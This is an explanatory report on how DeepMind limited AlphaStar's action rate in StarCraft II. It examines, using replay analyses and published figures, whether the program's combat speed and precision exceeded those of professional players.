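# AlphaStar's action-rate limits and how mechanical skill shaped its StarCraft strategy

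## StarCraft II, AlphaStar and how playing speed is measured

DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a strategy video game with a long-established professional scene. In December 2018, AlphaStar became the first program to beat a professional at the game, defeating two professional players by five games to none each. DeepMind argued in its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), that the program had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or a fuller view of the map.

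Many people who watched the games disagreed. Scientific American reported critics' complaint that the program's superhuman speed and precision made the contest unfair. The blog post *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* praised the program and objected only to DeepMind's suggestion that it had played under human-like limits. Korzekwa (2019) examined the replays for the research group AI Impacts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. He mostly agreed with the critics, but found the question harder to settle than they had made it look.

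DeepMind then tightened the limits on how fast AlphaStar could act, and in 2019 a new version reached Grandmaster, the top rank of the public ladder (the online ranking in which players climb by beating stronger opponents). AlphaStar's play can therefore be compared before and after the tighter limits, although DeepMind changed several other things in between.

### The game

Blizzard Entertainment publishes StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game. In the usual competitive form, two players face each other, each starting with a small base and a few workers. Workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, soldiers, more workers or research into better technology. A player who loses every building loses the game.

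StarCraft II players don't take turns; both can give orders throughout the game. The game engine advances 22 times a second, according to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021). Games tend to last more than ten minutes and sometimes more than an hour, so a choice made in the second minute may not benefit the player until the fifteenth.

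StarCraft II limits what players can see in two ways. A "fog of war" hides enemy units unless one of the player's own units is near enough to see them. Players therefore have to scout, and they can bluff by pretending to commit to one plan or by killing the enemy's scout before it sees anything. The screen also shows only a small part of the map, plus a rough overview, so players have to keep moving this "camera" and choosing where to focus their attention. AlphaStar always played under the fog, but its first version had no camera to move.

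Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Zerg or Protoss), whose units and buildings differ so much that professionals usually specialise in one. As in rock-paper-scissors, no army is best against everything. For instance, the Protoss Immortal normally beats the Stalker, a ranged Protoss unit that takes fewer resources to build, but other units beat the Immortal.

Players divide the work into "macro", which is managing the economy, production and technology, and "micro", which is controlling individual units, mostly in combat. Examples of micro include pulling a damaged soldier out of the line before it dies and pointing a whole army's fire at one target. Good micro can win a battle for the smaller army, but a human player has to run the base with the same hands and eyes. *APM is not everything in StarCraft* (Weber, 2011) notes that players of the original StarCraft who put too much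 effort into micro may fall behind in their economy.

### Why the balance assumes human hands

Blizzard adjusts the strength of units by watching how people use them. In one early patch, it weakened Snipe, a long-range shot used by the ghost, a Terran infantry unit. David Kim, a designer of the game, explained in a note preserved in Blizzplanet's *Situation Report* that professionals were massing ghosts and using Snipe to kill the most expensive Zerg units. Blizzard cut the shot's damage from 45 to 25 against most targets, so that a brood lord (a large flying Zerg unit) took ten shots to kill instead of six. The rules allowed massed ghosts, but human players had become good enough with them to spoil the game for their opponents.

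A unit's price and power seem to reflect what skilled people can get out of it. An ability that would be extremely powerful if someone could trigger it on thirty units separately, each at the right instant, may look quite harmless in a game between humans. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the Nature paper on the later AlphaStar, states that Blizzard designed the game with the limits of human reaction and speed in mind, and that removing those limits "changes the nature of the game".

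Vinyals and colleagues note that earlier StarCraft programs lost to good amateurs even though they executed tens of thousands of actions a minute or viewed the entire map at once. AlphaStar must therefore have had some strength that those programs lacked, and the dispute is over how much of its winning margin came from that strength and how much from its clicking.

### Counting actions

A player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM), and professionals average in the hundreds. Under the definition in Blizzard Entertainment's *Patch 1.4.3 Now Live*, APM counts every click and command the player issues. The same patch added effective actions per minute (EPM), which counts only "actual commands". According to Kim's note, the game had for a while left repeated clicking out of APM, but some players wanted the old figure back because it showed how fast their hands moved, so Blizzard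 kept both measures.

A player can send a soldier across the map by right-clicking the destination once or six times. The soldier takes the same path either way, but APM counts all six clicks, while EPM is meant to discard the extra five. Korzekwa tried this himself in two games against the built-in computer opponent, playing one normally and the other with as much pointless clicking and switching as he could manage outside combat. His APM rose from 50 to 130, and by his own account the two games went about equally well.

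EPM is therefore better than APM for comparing a human with a program that issues no idle commands, but someone still has to decide which commands are redundant. *Actions per Minute*, an article in the player-written encyclopedia Liquipedia, describes a tool for the original StarCraft that discarded any selection of a unit that was not followed by an order, and any repeated order to move to the same spot. But a player may select a unit just to check on it, or repeat an order because a bad connection might lose the first one. Neither APM nor EPM measures how difficult an action is, so ten precise clicks on ten moving soldiers can score the same as ordering ten units by holding down a key.

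An APM figure also depends on when it was recorded. StarCraft II now computes APM in real time, as Liquipedia's *Game Speed* explains, but it used a different clock before the expansion Legacy of the Void.

AlphaStar has no mouse or keyboard, so its speed is also measured in "agent actions". An agent action is a single command from its neural network, specifying what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. DeepMind's limits on the later version apply to agent actions, not to APM. A footnote to the company's October post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), explains how the two relate. One agent action combines a selection, an ability and a target, and the game may count it as up to three actions. Moving the camera counts as one agent action, but the game's APM counter ignores it. Ten agent actions could therefore show up as thirty on the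 counter, or as none if all ten moved the camera.

Average APM hides short bursts of play far above a player's usual rate, which were what critics cared about most. Suppose a player keeps up 200 APM for ten minutes, issuing 2,000 actions. If the player instead spends five seconds of one battle at 600 APM, they issue 50 actions in that time rather than about 17, but their average for the whole game rises only to about 203. Those five seconds can decide a battle. AlphaStar could therefore have had a lower average APM than a professional, as DeepMind reported in January, and still have played very fast at the moments that mattered.

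### How DeepMind trained the program

DeepMind first trained the network to imitate human players by predicting their next action in replays from everything visible so far. For the later version, Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 replays from players in the top 22 per cent. This stage produced the "supervised agent", which already played better than most people on the ladder.

The agent then trained by reinforcement learning. It played full games against other agents and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the training procedure shifted it towards the choices that had led to wins. On its own, this process tends to improve what the agent already does. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Its first clumsy attempts with aircraft lose games, so it stops using aircraft long before it could learn to use them well.

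DeepMind's main remedy was to keep the agent's play close to human play. At every step, the training procedure penalised the agent for differences between the probabilities it gave to its possible actions and those the supervised agent gave. (The difference was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.) This penalty is the "human prior". In some games, the main agents of the later version also earned extra reward for following a build order (the sequence of first buildings and units) from a randomly chosen human replay.

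AlphaStar's imitation of human replays makes it harder to tell what the action limits achieved. The replays contain players' pacing as well as their strategies, and DeepMind partly attributed the program's moderate average APM in January to imitation. If a later AlphaStar plays more like a person, the cause may be the limits, imitation, or both.

The opponents came from what DeepMind called the league, a growing population of past and present agents. An agent that plays only against its current self can cycle through strategies, forgetting how to beat earlier ones as it learns to beat the latest. Playing against frozen copies of old agents guards against this. The later league also included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, which the main agents then had to fix.

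The earlier league worked a little differently, which affects any judgement about variety. DeepMind gave its agents separate objectives, so one might aim to beat a particular rival and another to win while building more of a certain unit. It then picked several agents from the strongest mixture and used a different one in each game, so a professional who met five styles in five games was playing five agents. In the later version, all the variety had to come from a single network per race.

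### The matches and the three versions

DeepMind and Blizzard announced their joint project in November 2016 and released its tools in August 2017. The accompanying paper, *StarCraft II* (2017), already presented the game as attractive for research because it mixes fast micro with long-range planning.

On 12 December 2018, according to Korzekwa's timeline, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. Wünsch is a Zerg specialist but had to play Protoss, the only race AlphaStar could play. He later advised DeepMind on the tighter limits and is an author of the Nature paper. On 19 December, after another week of training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Komincz was the harder test because DeepMind ranked him among the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

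The company did not disclose either result until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. Komincz played one more game that day and beat a new agent that had to use a camera. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, reported that the machine had won ten games and the humans one.

In July 2019 Blizzard invited players in Europe to opt in to ladder games against AlphaStar. The notice, Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, said that the program would play anonymously and with stricter action limits than in January. The Nature paper appeared on 30 October 2019.

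The name AlphaStar thus refers to three different programs. This report labels the first by the month it was announced, although it played in December.

| Version | Games | View of the map | Races |
|---|---|---|---|
| January version | Ten games against TLO and MaNa, December 2018: won all ten | Raw interface: every visible unit on the whole map at once | Protoss |
| Camera prototype | One game against MaNa, 24 January 2019: lost | Camera interface: about one screen at a time | Protoss |
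| October version | Public ladder in Europe, 2019: reached Grandmaster with each race | Camera interface, with some exceptions | All three |

The camera prototype's defeat is weak evidence of how much the camera mattered. DeepMind had trained that agent for only seven days, which Korzekwa points out is half as long as the agents that beat Komincz in December. Komincz had also already played five games against those earlier agents, and he found a mistake in how the prototype handled its units and kept exploiting it. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most, but he could not rule out that the December agents had the same weakness.

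Public descriptions of the October version's camera limits disagree. Blizzard told players that AlphaStar would receive no information about an opponent outside its camera view and could move units only to places within that view. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the program still received the type and position of opposing units that were off camera but not under the fog. It could also select its own units anywhere, and only certain actions, such as constructing a building, required a target on screen. They add that the program seldom seemed to exploit these abilities, which they attribute to the human prior.

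## What the action limits allowed in January and October 2019

DeepMind's first StarCraft II agents could not act in bursts. In the experiments in the 2017 paper *StarCraft II*, an agent acted once every eight steps of the game engine. The researchers put this at about 180 APM and called it a reasonable pace for an intermediate player. The agent got about 14 actions in any five seconds, whether it was fighting or waiting for a building to finish, and it could not save any for later.

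With each command, AlphaStar also chose how long to wait before observing the game again. It first learned this timing from human replays, and reinforcement learning could then shorten or lengthen the waits wherever that won more games. This training rewarded concentrating actions where they were worth most, which in StarCraft is usually in battle. DeepMind's cap limited how far AlphaStar could do this.

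### The January limits

Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar team with David Silver, gave the January limits in a Reddit Q&A the two held the day after the broadcast. The agent could issue at most 600 APM over 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over 60 seconds. The system ignored any action beyond those limits. Vinyals said DeepMind had consulted Wünsch and Blizzard and taken the values from human statistics.

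A rate of 600 a minute, kept up for five seconds, comes to 50 actions. The other limits come to 100 actions in 15 seconds, 160 in 30 seconds and 300 in a minute, and the agent had to obey all four at once. Here is a minute that does so and still leaves plenty of room for a fight:

| Seconds | Phase | Agent actions | Rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | Running the base | 25 | 60 |
| 25–30 | Start of the fight | 50 | 600 |
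| 30–40 | Rest of the fight | 50 | 300 |
| 40–60 | Running the base | 20 | 60 |

The fight uses up the full 5-second and 15-second allowances. Yet the minute contains only 145 actions, which is fewer than even the slow agents of 2017 would have issued and less than half of what the 60-second limit allowed.

The agent could even have acted at 264 APM for the other 55 seconds and still fitted in one burst of 50 actions. The busiest 30 seconds would then contain exactly the 160 actions allowed, and the full minute would contain 292. The limits over longer periods therefore hardly constrained an agent that fought one short battle a minute.

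The rule also didn't require the agent to spread its actions across the five seconds. It could take all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000 a minute, if it took none in the other four. AlphaStar probably couldn't have gone that fast, because it issued one command each time it observed the game, and the engine advances only about 22 steps a second. At one command per step, 50 actions would take a little over two seconds, which is still a rate of more than 1,300 a minute.

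Vinyals did not say whether the windows slid continuously or were fixed blocks. Fixed blocks would have been a looser limit, since the agent could have taken 50 actions at the end of one block and 50 more at the start of the next. The example above is within the limits either way.

### The October limit

For the October version, Vinyals and colleagues replaced the four limits with one. A "monitoring layer" between the network and the game limited the agent to 22 non-duplicate actions in a five-second window. The researchers acknowledge that there is no generally accepted standard of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers, and say they developed the conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees.

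They also describe the cap as creating an "action economy", in which the agent has to choose what to use its actions on. If it uses all 22 in the first two seconds of a skirmish, it has none left for a second skirmish or for its base until the window moves on.

The October cap has no separate limits for longer periods, but these follow from multiplying it up:

| Window | January maximum | October maximum | Reduction |
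|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 | 22 | 56% |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 66 | 34% |
| 30 seconds | 160 | 132 | 18% |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 264 | 12% |

DeepMind cut the five-second burst limit by more than half but barely changed the sustained rate, which was a sensible response to the complaints about bursts. The October agent could not reach 25 actions in any five seconds, a rate the January agent could have averaged for a whole minute.

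In a minute with a single five-second battle, the October agent could take at most 264 actions. The January agent could match that pace outside the battle and take 28 more actions than the October agent during it, for a total of 292.

The October cap may have made no difference over a single second, though. Like the January cap, it didn't require actions to be spaced out, so the agent could use all 22 in one second, or about one for every step of the game engine. If neither version could issue more than one command per step, both could play the first second of a fight equally fast. The October agent would then have had no actions left for four seconds, while the January agent could have continued for a little over another second.

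These percentages compare the written rules, and the change in useful actions may have been smaller or larger. The October cap exempts duplicates, but Vinyals did not mention such an exemption in January. He said that the agents often repeated move orders pointlessly, a habit they had picked up from human replays, and these repeats would have used up part of the January allowance. If ten of the 50 actions in a burst were pointless repeats, useful actions would have fallen from 40 to 22, or by 45%.

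The Nature paper does not explain what counts as a duplicate action, and some repeated commands have an additional effect. Sending a soldier to the same spot twice is pointless, but telling a building twice to train a soldier can produce two soldiers. AlphaStar's commands also had a "repeat" setting, which issued the same action several times. The October agent may therefore have been able to take somewhat more than 22 useful actions in five seconds, though repeated orders of this kind probably help more with production than with moving individual soldiers in a fight.

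Camera moves, however, made the October limit stricter by comparison, because each one counted toward the agent's 22 actions per five seconds, whereas the January agent had no camera to move. In the Reddit session, Vinyals said that a game took about 1,000 moves without the camera and could take two or three times as many with it. An agent that used half of its actions on the camera would have had only 11 left for commands in each five-second period.

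### Why the screen showed higher numbers

Spectators of the January games saw APM readings above 1,000 during fights, and some concluded that AlphaStar had broken its limit of 600. When one viewer pointed to such a moment in the broadcast, Vinyals answered that the limit applied to agent actions and that Blizzard counts some actions more than once.

The counter gives two points for a command with a target, such as attacking or constructing a building. It gives one point for a right-click, for selecting units, or for a command without a target, such as stopping or training a unit. The spectator display averages the points over the last five seconds, so even a short burst shows up clearly.

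When a player selects one Stalker and orders it to teleport to a particular spot with Blink, the counter gives one point for the selection and two for the Blink, whether the player is a person or AlphaStar. A person needs separate inputs for the two steps, but AlphaStar could do both with one agent action. If each of the 50 actions in a January burst scored three points, the display would show 1,800 APM without AlphaStar breaking the rule. At the October cap of 22 actions, it would show 792 APM.

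This means DeepMind didn't break its rule, but it raises doubt about how the company chose the values. People's APM figures normally come from a counter like Blizzard's. *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* reports that humans typically make between 30 and 300 actions a minute, and that professionals often spike above 500. A cap of 600 APM over five seconds therefore looks close to a professional's peak.

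If DeepMind took the figure of 600 from the game's counter and applied it directly to agent actions, the cap was up to three times looser than the human rates it was based on. Vinyals did not say whether the company had converted between the two measures. Even a correct conversion would not have accounted for the repeated, useless clicks that partly produce people's highest readings.

The October figures mostly agree with the arithmetic. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's APM on the ladder, as the game counted it, peaked at 755 as Terran and 621 as Protoss, both below the 792 possible with 22 actions at three points each. As Zerg it reached 1,192, probably because duplicate actions were exempt from the limit. Its Zerg peak in EPM was 823, so excluding redundant commands removes most of the excess.

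### Reaction delays

An action cap does not determine how soon a player responds to something new. DeepMind reported in January that AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average between observing the game and acting. On Reddit, Silver broke this figure down into three parts:

- 250 milliseconds between one look at the game and the next
- 50 milliseconds for the network to compute an action
- 50 milliseconds for messages to pass between the game and the program

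According to Silver, only about 100 milliseconds passed between observing and acting, and the agent was not observing the game for the other 250 milliseconds. AlphaStar could therefore respond in about a tenth of a second to an enemy soldier that appeared just before an observation, but it would not detect one that appeared just afterward until the next observation.

For October, Vinyals and colleagues report a delay of about 110 milliseconds for communication and computing, which applied in live games but not in training. The agent also chose how long to wait before acting again, which averaged 370 milliseconds and could be several seconds. Adding the two as Silver did gives 480 milliseconds, noticeably longer than in January.

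However, the training setup diagram in the same paper labels the chosen wait as about 200 milliseconds, which would make the total about 310, slightly faster than in January. Vinyals and colleagues do not explain the difference. The larger figure has better support, since the measured waits in their plot average 369 milliseconds. The smaller one may describe a typical wait, with a few very long ones raising the average, but this is a guess.

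The part of the delay that the agent could not choose barely changed, rising from about 100 to about 110 milliseconds. The rest was learned, and the network could shorten it whenever acting sooner seemed worthwhile. Much of a game is quiet building, so the average delay over a whole game is a poor measure of how quickly AlphaStar reacted in a battle.

Looking at the game every 250 milliseconds gives 240 looks a minute, and looking every 370 gives about 160. AlphaStar could issue at most one command per look, so both versions stayed well below their one-minute limits on average. Those limits can seldom have mattered, but the five-second limits could affect how AlphaStar fought.

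### What the camera did and did not restrict

The January agents had no camera, but DeepMind argued that they still seemed to focus on one place at a time and "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. They didn't have to, since they could follow three battles at once without using any actions to look around. On the camera interface, 30 camera moves a minute would have used 11% of the 264 actions the October agent was allowed.

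The October camera showed a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units (a small soldier is about three-quarters of a unit wide). For an enemy unit outside the rectangle but not under the fog, the agent received the owner, the position and what Vinyals and colleagues call the "display type". The display type records, for example, whether the entry is a remembered image of a building now under the fog, but it does not identify the kind of unit. The agent therefore knew roughly what a person learns from a coloured dot on the overview map. It had to move the camera to find out whether the dot was a worker or an Immortal, and how badly damaged it was.

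The camera also limited what AlphaStar knew about cloaked units, which are invisible apart from a faint shimmer that a person can easily miss even when looking straight at it. Vinyals said in January that DeepMind had added a signal marking any position with a cloaked unit, and an agent without a camera could receive that signal from anywhere it had vision. In October, cloaked enemies appeared in the agent's list only when they were on camera. Neither version could target cloaked units without a detector (a unit or building that reveals them), but knowing they are there helps a player prepare.

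The camera restricted AlphaStar's view much more than its orders, most of which could still target points off screen. The agent chose points on the ground from the same 256-by-256 grid whether or not they were on camera. Vinyals and colleagues note that this made it more accurate than a person at aiming off screen but less accurate on screen, where a person can click much more finely.

### What neither version's limits covered

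AlphaStar used the coarse grid only to choose points on the ground. To attack a particular unit, it picked the unit from a list. A person has to move a cursor onto a moving target, often in a crowd, and tends to miss more when hurrying. AlphaStar's aim did not get worse during a burst of fast actions.

AlphaStar could also give an order to any set of its units with one agent action. If five badly damaged Stalkers were scattered among twenty, it could pull out exactly those five. A person can draw a box around a group, click on units one by one, or recall a group prepared in advance, but selecting five scattered Stalkers would take several careful clicks, and which five need to retreat changes from second to second.

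The 2017 interface was closer to a human player's than AlphaStar's was. Its agents selected units with tools such as a box on the screen, and the researchers considered it an advantage that agents would not need superhuman APM to instruct units individually. AlphaStar could select units more flexibly, which made each action more powerful in a way that action counts don't measure.

AlphaStar also received exact information that people must remember or infer. Vinyals and colleagues list the time until a unit can attack again, the armour upgrades of a visible enemy, and units hidden beneath other units. A player who knows exactly when an enemy can next fire can tell how long it is safe to stay in range.

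The game executed exactly the action AlphaStar chose, so the program could not misclick through a slip of the hand. It could still choose a clumsy action, and Vinyals said that some apparent misclicks may have come from imitating human replays. He and his colleagues acknowledge in the Nature paper that such precise execution makes agent actions hard to compare with human ones. In his statement for the paper, Wünsch called the October version's control "excellent and precise" but thought that a human could in theory match it. He had helped to set the limits, so his assessment is not independent.

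## What the replays show about AlphaStar's speed in combat

DeepMind published a chart of each side's speed in the ten December games with its January announcement. AlphaStar averaged 277 APM, Komincz 390 and Wünsch 678. DeepMind called AlphaStar's rate significantly lower than the professionals', "although its actions may be more precise".

Many readers took this to mean that speed did not explain AlphaStar's wins. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players* (2019) pointed to Wünsch's higher average and concluded that AlphaStar had won "not through preternatural speed" but through strategies it had learned. A StarCraft community site's report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, gave all three averages just after saying that DeepMind had kept the program's speed in line with that of human professionals.

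DeepMind also released the replays of all eleven games, including the exhibition game that AlphaStar lost. A StarCraft II replay is a list of the commands each player gave, which the game engine runs again to reproduce the match. Anyone can therefore count the commands in a few seconds of any fight, and these counts give a very different impression of AlphaStar's speed.

### Why the averages misled

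Wünsch's figure of 678 mostly reflects how he used his keyboard. On 29 January, five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification to the chart, explaining that his figure was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys and a particular way of managing control groups. A control group is a set of units or buildings that a player assigns to a number key to select them again quickly. Wünsch's key bindings added units to one group while removing them from another.

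Holding down a rapid-fire hotkey repeats a command, much as holding down a letter key repeats the letter. Korzekwa notes that changing computer and keyboard settings can raise the rate to more than 100 repeats a second, or 6,000 APM. At that rate, holding a key for one second every minute would add 100 to a player's average APM.

Komincz's 390 is a better comparison, but it also includes some redundant actions. *APM types*, a guide to replay-analysis measures, defines redundancy as the share of a player's actions that the software classifies as ineffective. By that definition, 29% of Komincz's actions would have to be redundant for his effective rate to fall to AlphaStar's 277, and 59% of Wünsch's. Neither seems impossible. AlphaStar's effective rate was itself below 277, because it needlessly repeated some of its move orders. The averages therefore don't show who played faster even over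 a whole game, and they don't measure bursts.

In the same clarification, DeepMind conceded that AlphaStar's "effective APM bursts are sometimes higher than both players". The admission is unusually good evidence because the company had no reason to exaggerate AlphaStar's speed. It also refers to effective actions, so the bursts can't be explained by pointless clicking that AlphaStar had copied from people. But DeepMind did not say how much higher the bursts were, how long they lasted or how often they happened, and it did not revise its claim that better decisions had won the matches.

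### What the two sides did at their fastest

Korzekwa tried to supply those numbers in his September 2019 study. He began with AlphaStar's second game against Komincz, which he divided into five-second blocks. Komincz averaged 270 APM over the game and AlphaStar averaged 180. In their fastest blocks, Komincz reached 615 APM and AlphaStar reached 495.

Korzekwa then looked at the commands themselves. Komincz reached his peak speed early in the game, when there was little to do, by switching back and forth between his workers and the building that produces them without giving either any orders. Korzekwa wasn't sure why. Komincz may have been warming up his fingers, watching two things at once or just keeping busy.

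AlphaStar's action rate peaked near the end of the game, in the fight that probably won it. AlphaStar kept its army together on the way into Komincz's base and avoided spots where the army would be vulnerable. It concentrated fire on the weakest targets, lifted some of Komincz's units off the ground to disable them, and attacked his workers once most of his army was dead. A few of its commands went to production at its own base, but nearly all the rest were part of the fight and needed exact timing.

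Over five seconds, 495 APM is about 41 actions, and Komincz's 615 APM is about 51. Removing his 51 actions might not have noticeably changed the game.

Both averages in this game are about a third below the ones in DeepMind's chart, although AlphaStar's is roughly 70% of Komincz's in each case. The second game may have been a slow one, but it seems at least as likely that Korzekwa's software, a replay analyser called Scelight, counts actions differently than DeepMind did. His numbers are therefore safest for comparing players with one another, and can't be compared directly with DeepMind's cap of 600 agent actions a minute or with the readings above 1,000 that spectators saw on screen.

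### How fast professionals fight

If people reach their highest speeds outside combat, it is more useful to compare AlphaStar with their speed in combat. Korzekwa asked members of a StarCraft forum on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, then searched an online library for tournament replays that included them. He found 51 files and ended up with 15. Some of the others were too old to open in the current game, and he skipped the rest because they repeated a player, a map or a pairing of races, or because he already had what seemed to be enough data.

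For each player, he took the three highest five-second peaks on Scelight's graph, watched those moments in the game and noted whether the player was mainly fighting. He also recorded two to four five-second stretches when the player was clearly mainly fighting. With the five AlphaStar games against Komincz, he had 20 games and roughly ten readings from each.

| Five-second peaks | APM | Actions in five seconds |
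|---|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat, frequently reached | 550–600 | 46–50 |
| Professionals in combat, usual range | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| Professionals in combat, highest that Korzekwa would vouch for | 400–450 | 33–38 |
| AlphaStar in combat, lowest peak in any win over Komincz | Just under 500 | About 41 |

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat in 14 cases, and in six it stayed above 500 for longer than five seconds. One professional won a tournament game with a combat peak of only 215 APM, though Korzekwa said he might have missed a faster moment in that game. He thought a limit of around 215 would be reasonable for AlphaStar, since a person had evidently won at that speed.

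The size of AlphaStar's advantage depends heavily on which row of the table is used for comparison. A burst of 500 APM is 1.4 to 2.5 times the usual human rate in combat, but only 11 to 25% above the highest human figures that Korzekwa accepted.

Those highest figures are also the least certain. The professionals' combat readings had a long tail of higher values, but Korzekwa found orders to produce units and repeated clicks mixed in with the fighting in the fastest ones. His best example is a ten-second stretch by Joona "Serral" Sotala, a Zerg player and one of the best in the world. Sotala had just been directing two battles and was now managing his base while still giving some orders on the battlefield. He made about 100 actions in those ten seconds, or 600 APM.

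About a third of Sotala's actions came from holding down a key to turn a batch of larvae into soldiers. Without those, Sotala's rate was about 400 APM, close to the ceiling that Korzekwa suggested for combat, but not all of the remaining actions were combat commands.

### How far to trust the count

Korzekwa acknowledged several weaknesses in the study. He relied on a small number of people to name fast players. He judged by eye what counted as combat, and he is not an expert on the game. Scelight seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, so a five-second block of combat could include a burst of production from just before the fight. He called that length somewhat arbitrary. The software also left out some actions, such as camera movements, and he had not studied its code closely enough to know what else it might be doing.

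Some of these problems probably favour the humans. Korzekwa looked for the fastest players he could find, so an ordinary professional would presumably fare worse against AlphaStar. Fixed blocks also make everybody's bursts look smaller. If a player makes 50 actions in five seconds, split evenly across two blocks, and does nothing else in either block, the graph shows 300 APM twice instead of 600 once.

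The sampling has another problem that Korzekwa doesn't list, and it works in the opposite direction. AlphaStar tended to be fastest in fights, so taking the three highest peaks on the graph would catch its fastest fighting automatically. The professionals tended to be fastest outside fights, so their combat figures depended more on the stretches that Korzekwa picked out himself, and he could easily have missed their fastest ones.

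The comparison also mixes races, because AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, while Korzekwa deliberately varied the pairings in his human sample. Race can matter a lot, as with Sotala's larvae, which only a Zerg player has. A sample of only Protoss games would have made the comparison cleaner, and a separate figure for Komincz's combat peaks in the AlphaStar games would have been better still.

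Errors like these could plausibly shift the human ceiling by 50 APM or more, and AlphaStar's lead over that ceiling is only 50 to 100 APM. Based on the action count alone, the claim that AlphaStar was "faster than any professional in combat" is probably right, but not by a comfortable margin. Korzekwa's case is stronger because he also reports that AlphaStar made its bursts with perfect accuracy, no control-group switching and no redundant clicks.

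That last part is perhaps too generous, because Vinyals said the agents often repeated move orders. But DeepMind's concession was about bursts of effective actions, so the advantage seems to remain even without the repeats.

### Pietikäinen's larger numbers

The best-known critique of AlphaStar's speed, an essay Aleksi Pietikäinen published months before Korzekwa's study, made the gap between AlphaStar and humans look much wider. Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had won through superhuman execution. According to summaries of the essay, AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second, while the human limit is about 500 APM for anything longer than a second or two.

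Pietikäinen also used Sotala as the human benchmark. Summarising the comparison in a comment under his post *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Shamus Young wrote that Sotala was the fastest player in the world, 50% faster than the next, and that Sotala's average EPM might have been close to AlphaStar's. During a fight, however, Young wrote that AlphaStar could take two or even three times as many actions as Sotala.

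The figures of 1,000 and 1,500 could still be consistent with both DeepMind's cap and Korzekwa's measurements if they came from the game's own counter, which can give a single agent action up to three points. A reading of 1,000 APM means about 83 points in the previous five seconds, which takes at least 28 agent actions. A reading of 1,500 means 125 points, which takes at least 42 actions, within the 50 that DeepMind allowed in that time. Because the display averages over five seconds, even a momentary reading of 1,500 reflects five seconds of very fast play.

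Korzekwa's bursts of about 500 and the on-screen bursts of over 1,000 may well be the same fights, counted in two ways. Even if they are, Pietikäinen and Korzekwa disagree about how AlphaStar's speed compares with people's. Pietikäinen put it at two or three times that of the fastest player alive, while Korzekwa's numbers give a similar ratio only against the slower part of the usual human range.

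Pietikäinen's human limit is too low if it refers to ordinary APM, since Korzekwa measured Sotala at 600 APM for ten seconds. As a limit on deliberate combat commands, it looks about right, and a little above Korzekwa's own estimate. But then AlphaStar's actions would have to be counted with the same counting program and the same rules for discarding redundant actions. Korzekwa's smaller ratio is safer to use because he ran both sides through one program and described how he chose the moments to measure.

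### Speed, precision and fighting on several fronts

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews contests between people and game-playing programs and proposes several kinds of fairness. One of them, "output fairness", requires both sides to act on the game in the same ways and under the same constraints, with speed and precision listed separately. According to the paper, AlphaStar was criticized mainly for being too efficient at controlling many units at once. That could mean it gave more commands, gave more exact ones, or could give them in several places at nearly the same time. Replays are much better evidence for some of these possibilities than for others.

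Speed is the easiest thing to measure because a replay records the commands and their times. The only real disagreements are about which commands to count and how to group them.

Precision is much harder to measure from a replay, because the replay records the order the game received, not the one the player meant to give. If a player wants to pull back a badly damaged Stalker but clicks on the healthy one beside it, the replay shows an ordinary order to the healthy Stalker. An analyst could search for orders that a player quickly corrected, but a correction looks just like a change of mind. There is no need to look for misclicks by AlphaStar, because it specified its targets directly instead of using a mouse.

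Poor aim also makes people look faster than they are. An anonymous poster in the discussion of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* pointed out that professionals add extra clicks because they know their aim is imperfect, especially when they are spreading units out so that one explosion can't hit them all. The poster added that the game's EPM figure removes only the most obvious spam, so many of these extra clicks would still be counted.

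For example, if a professional playing at 450 APM misses with one click in five and has to click again each time, only 360 of those actions a minute do what the player wanted. If all of AlphaStar's 500 do, its lead grows from 11% to 39%. The miss rate is invented, but any realistic rate would also widen the lead. A small lead in speed can therefore mean a large lead in useful commands, which is probably the best reason to call AlphaStar's bursts superhuman even if Korzekwa's human ceiling is somewhat too low.

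Replays could partly measure how a player fights on several fronts. Many commands have a target on the map, so an analyst could count how often a player gives orders in two places more than a screen apart within a second. Korzekwa did not do this, but he observed that AlphaStar controlled units across the map simultaneously "to great effect" against Komincz. To him, the camera prototype seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army.

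DeepMind's figure of about 30 context switches a minute is an average over a whole game, so, like its APM averages, it doesn't show how fast AlphaStar was in battle. An agent could average one switch every two seconds while switching several times a second during a three-sided battle and hardly at all while building its base.

APM undercounts a human player's effort in a fight spread across three places, because it leaves out the camera movements the player has to make. Komincz's hands were therefore busier in such a fight than his APM suggests, but part of that work went into seeing what AlphaStar could see without moving the camera.

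### Whether the bursts decided the matches

The replays show that in bursts of combat, the January version's combined speed and accuracy exceeded what professionals have clearly achieved. Korzekwa judged the advantage large enough to have "substantially influenced the match" and thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed.

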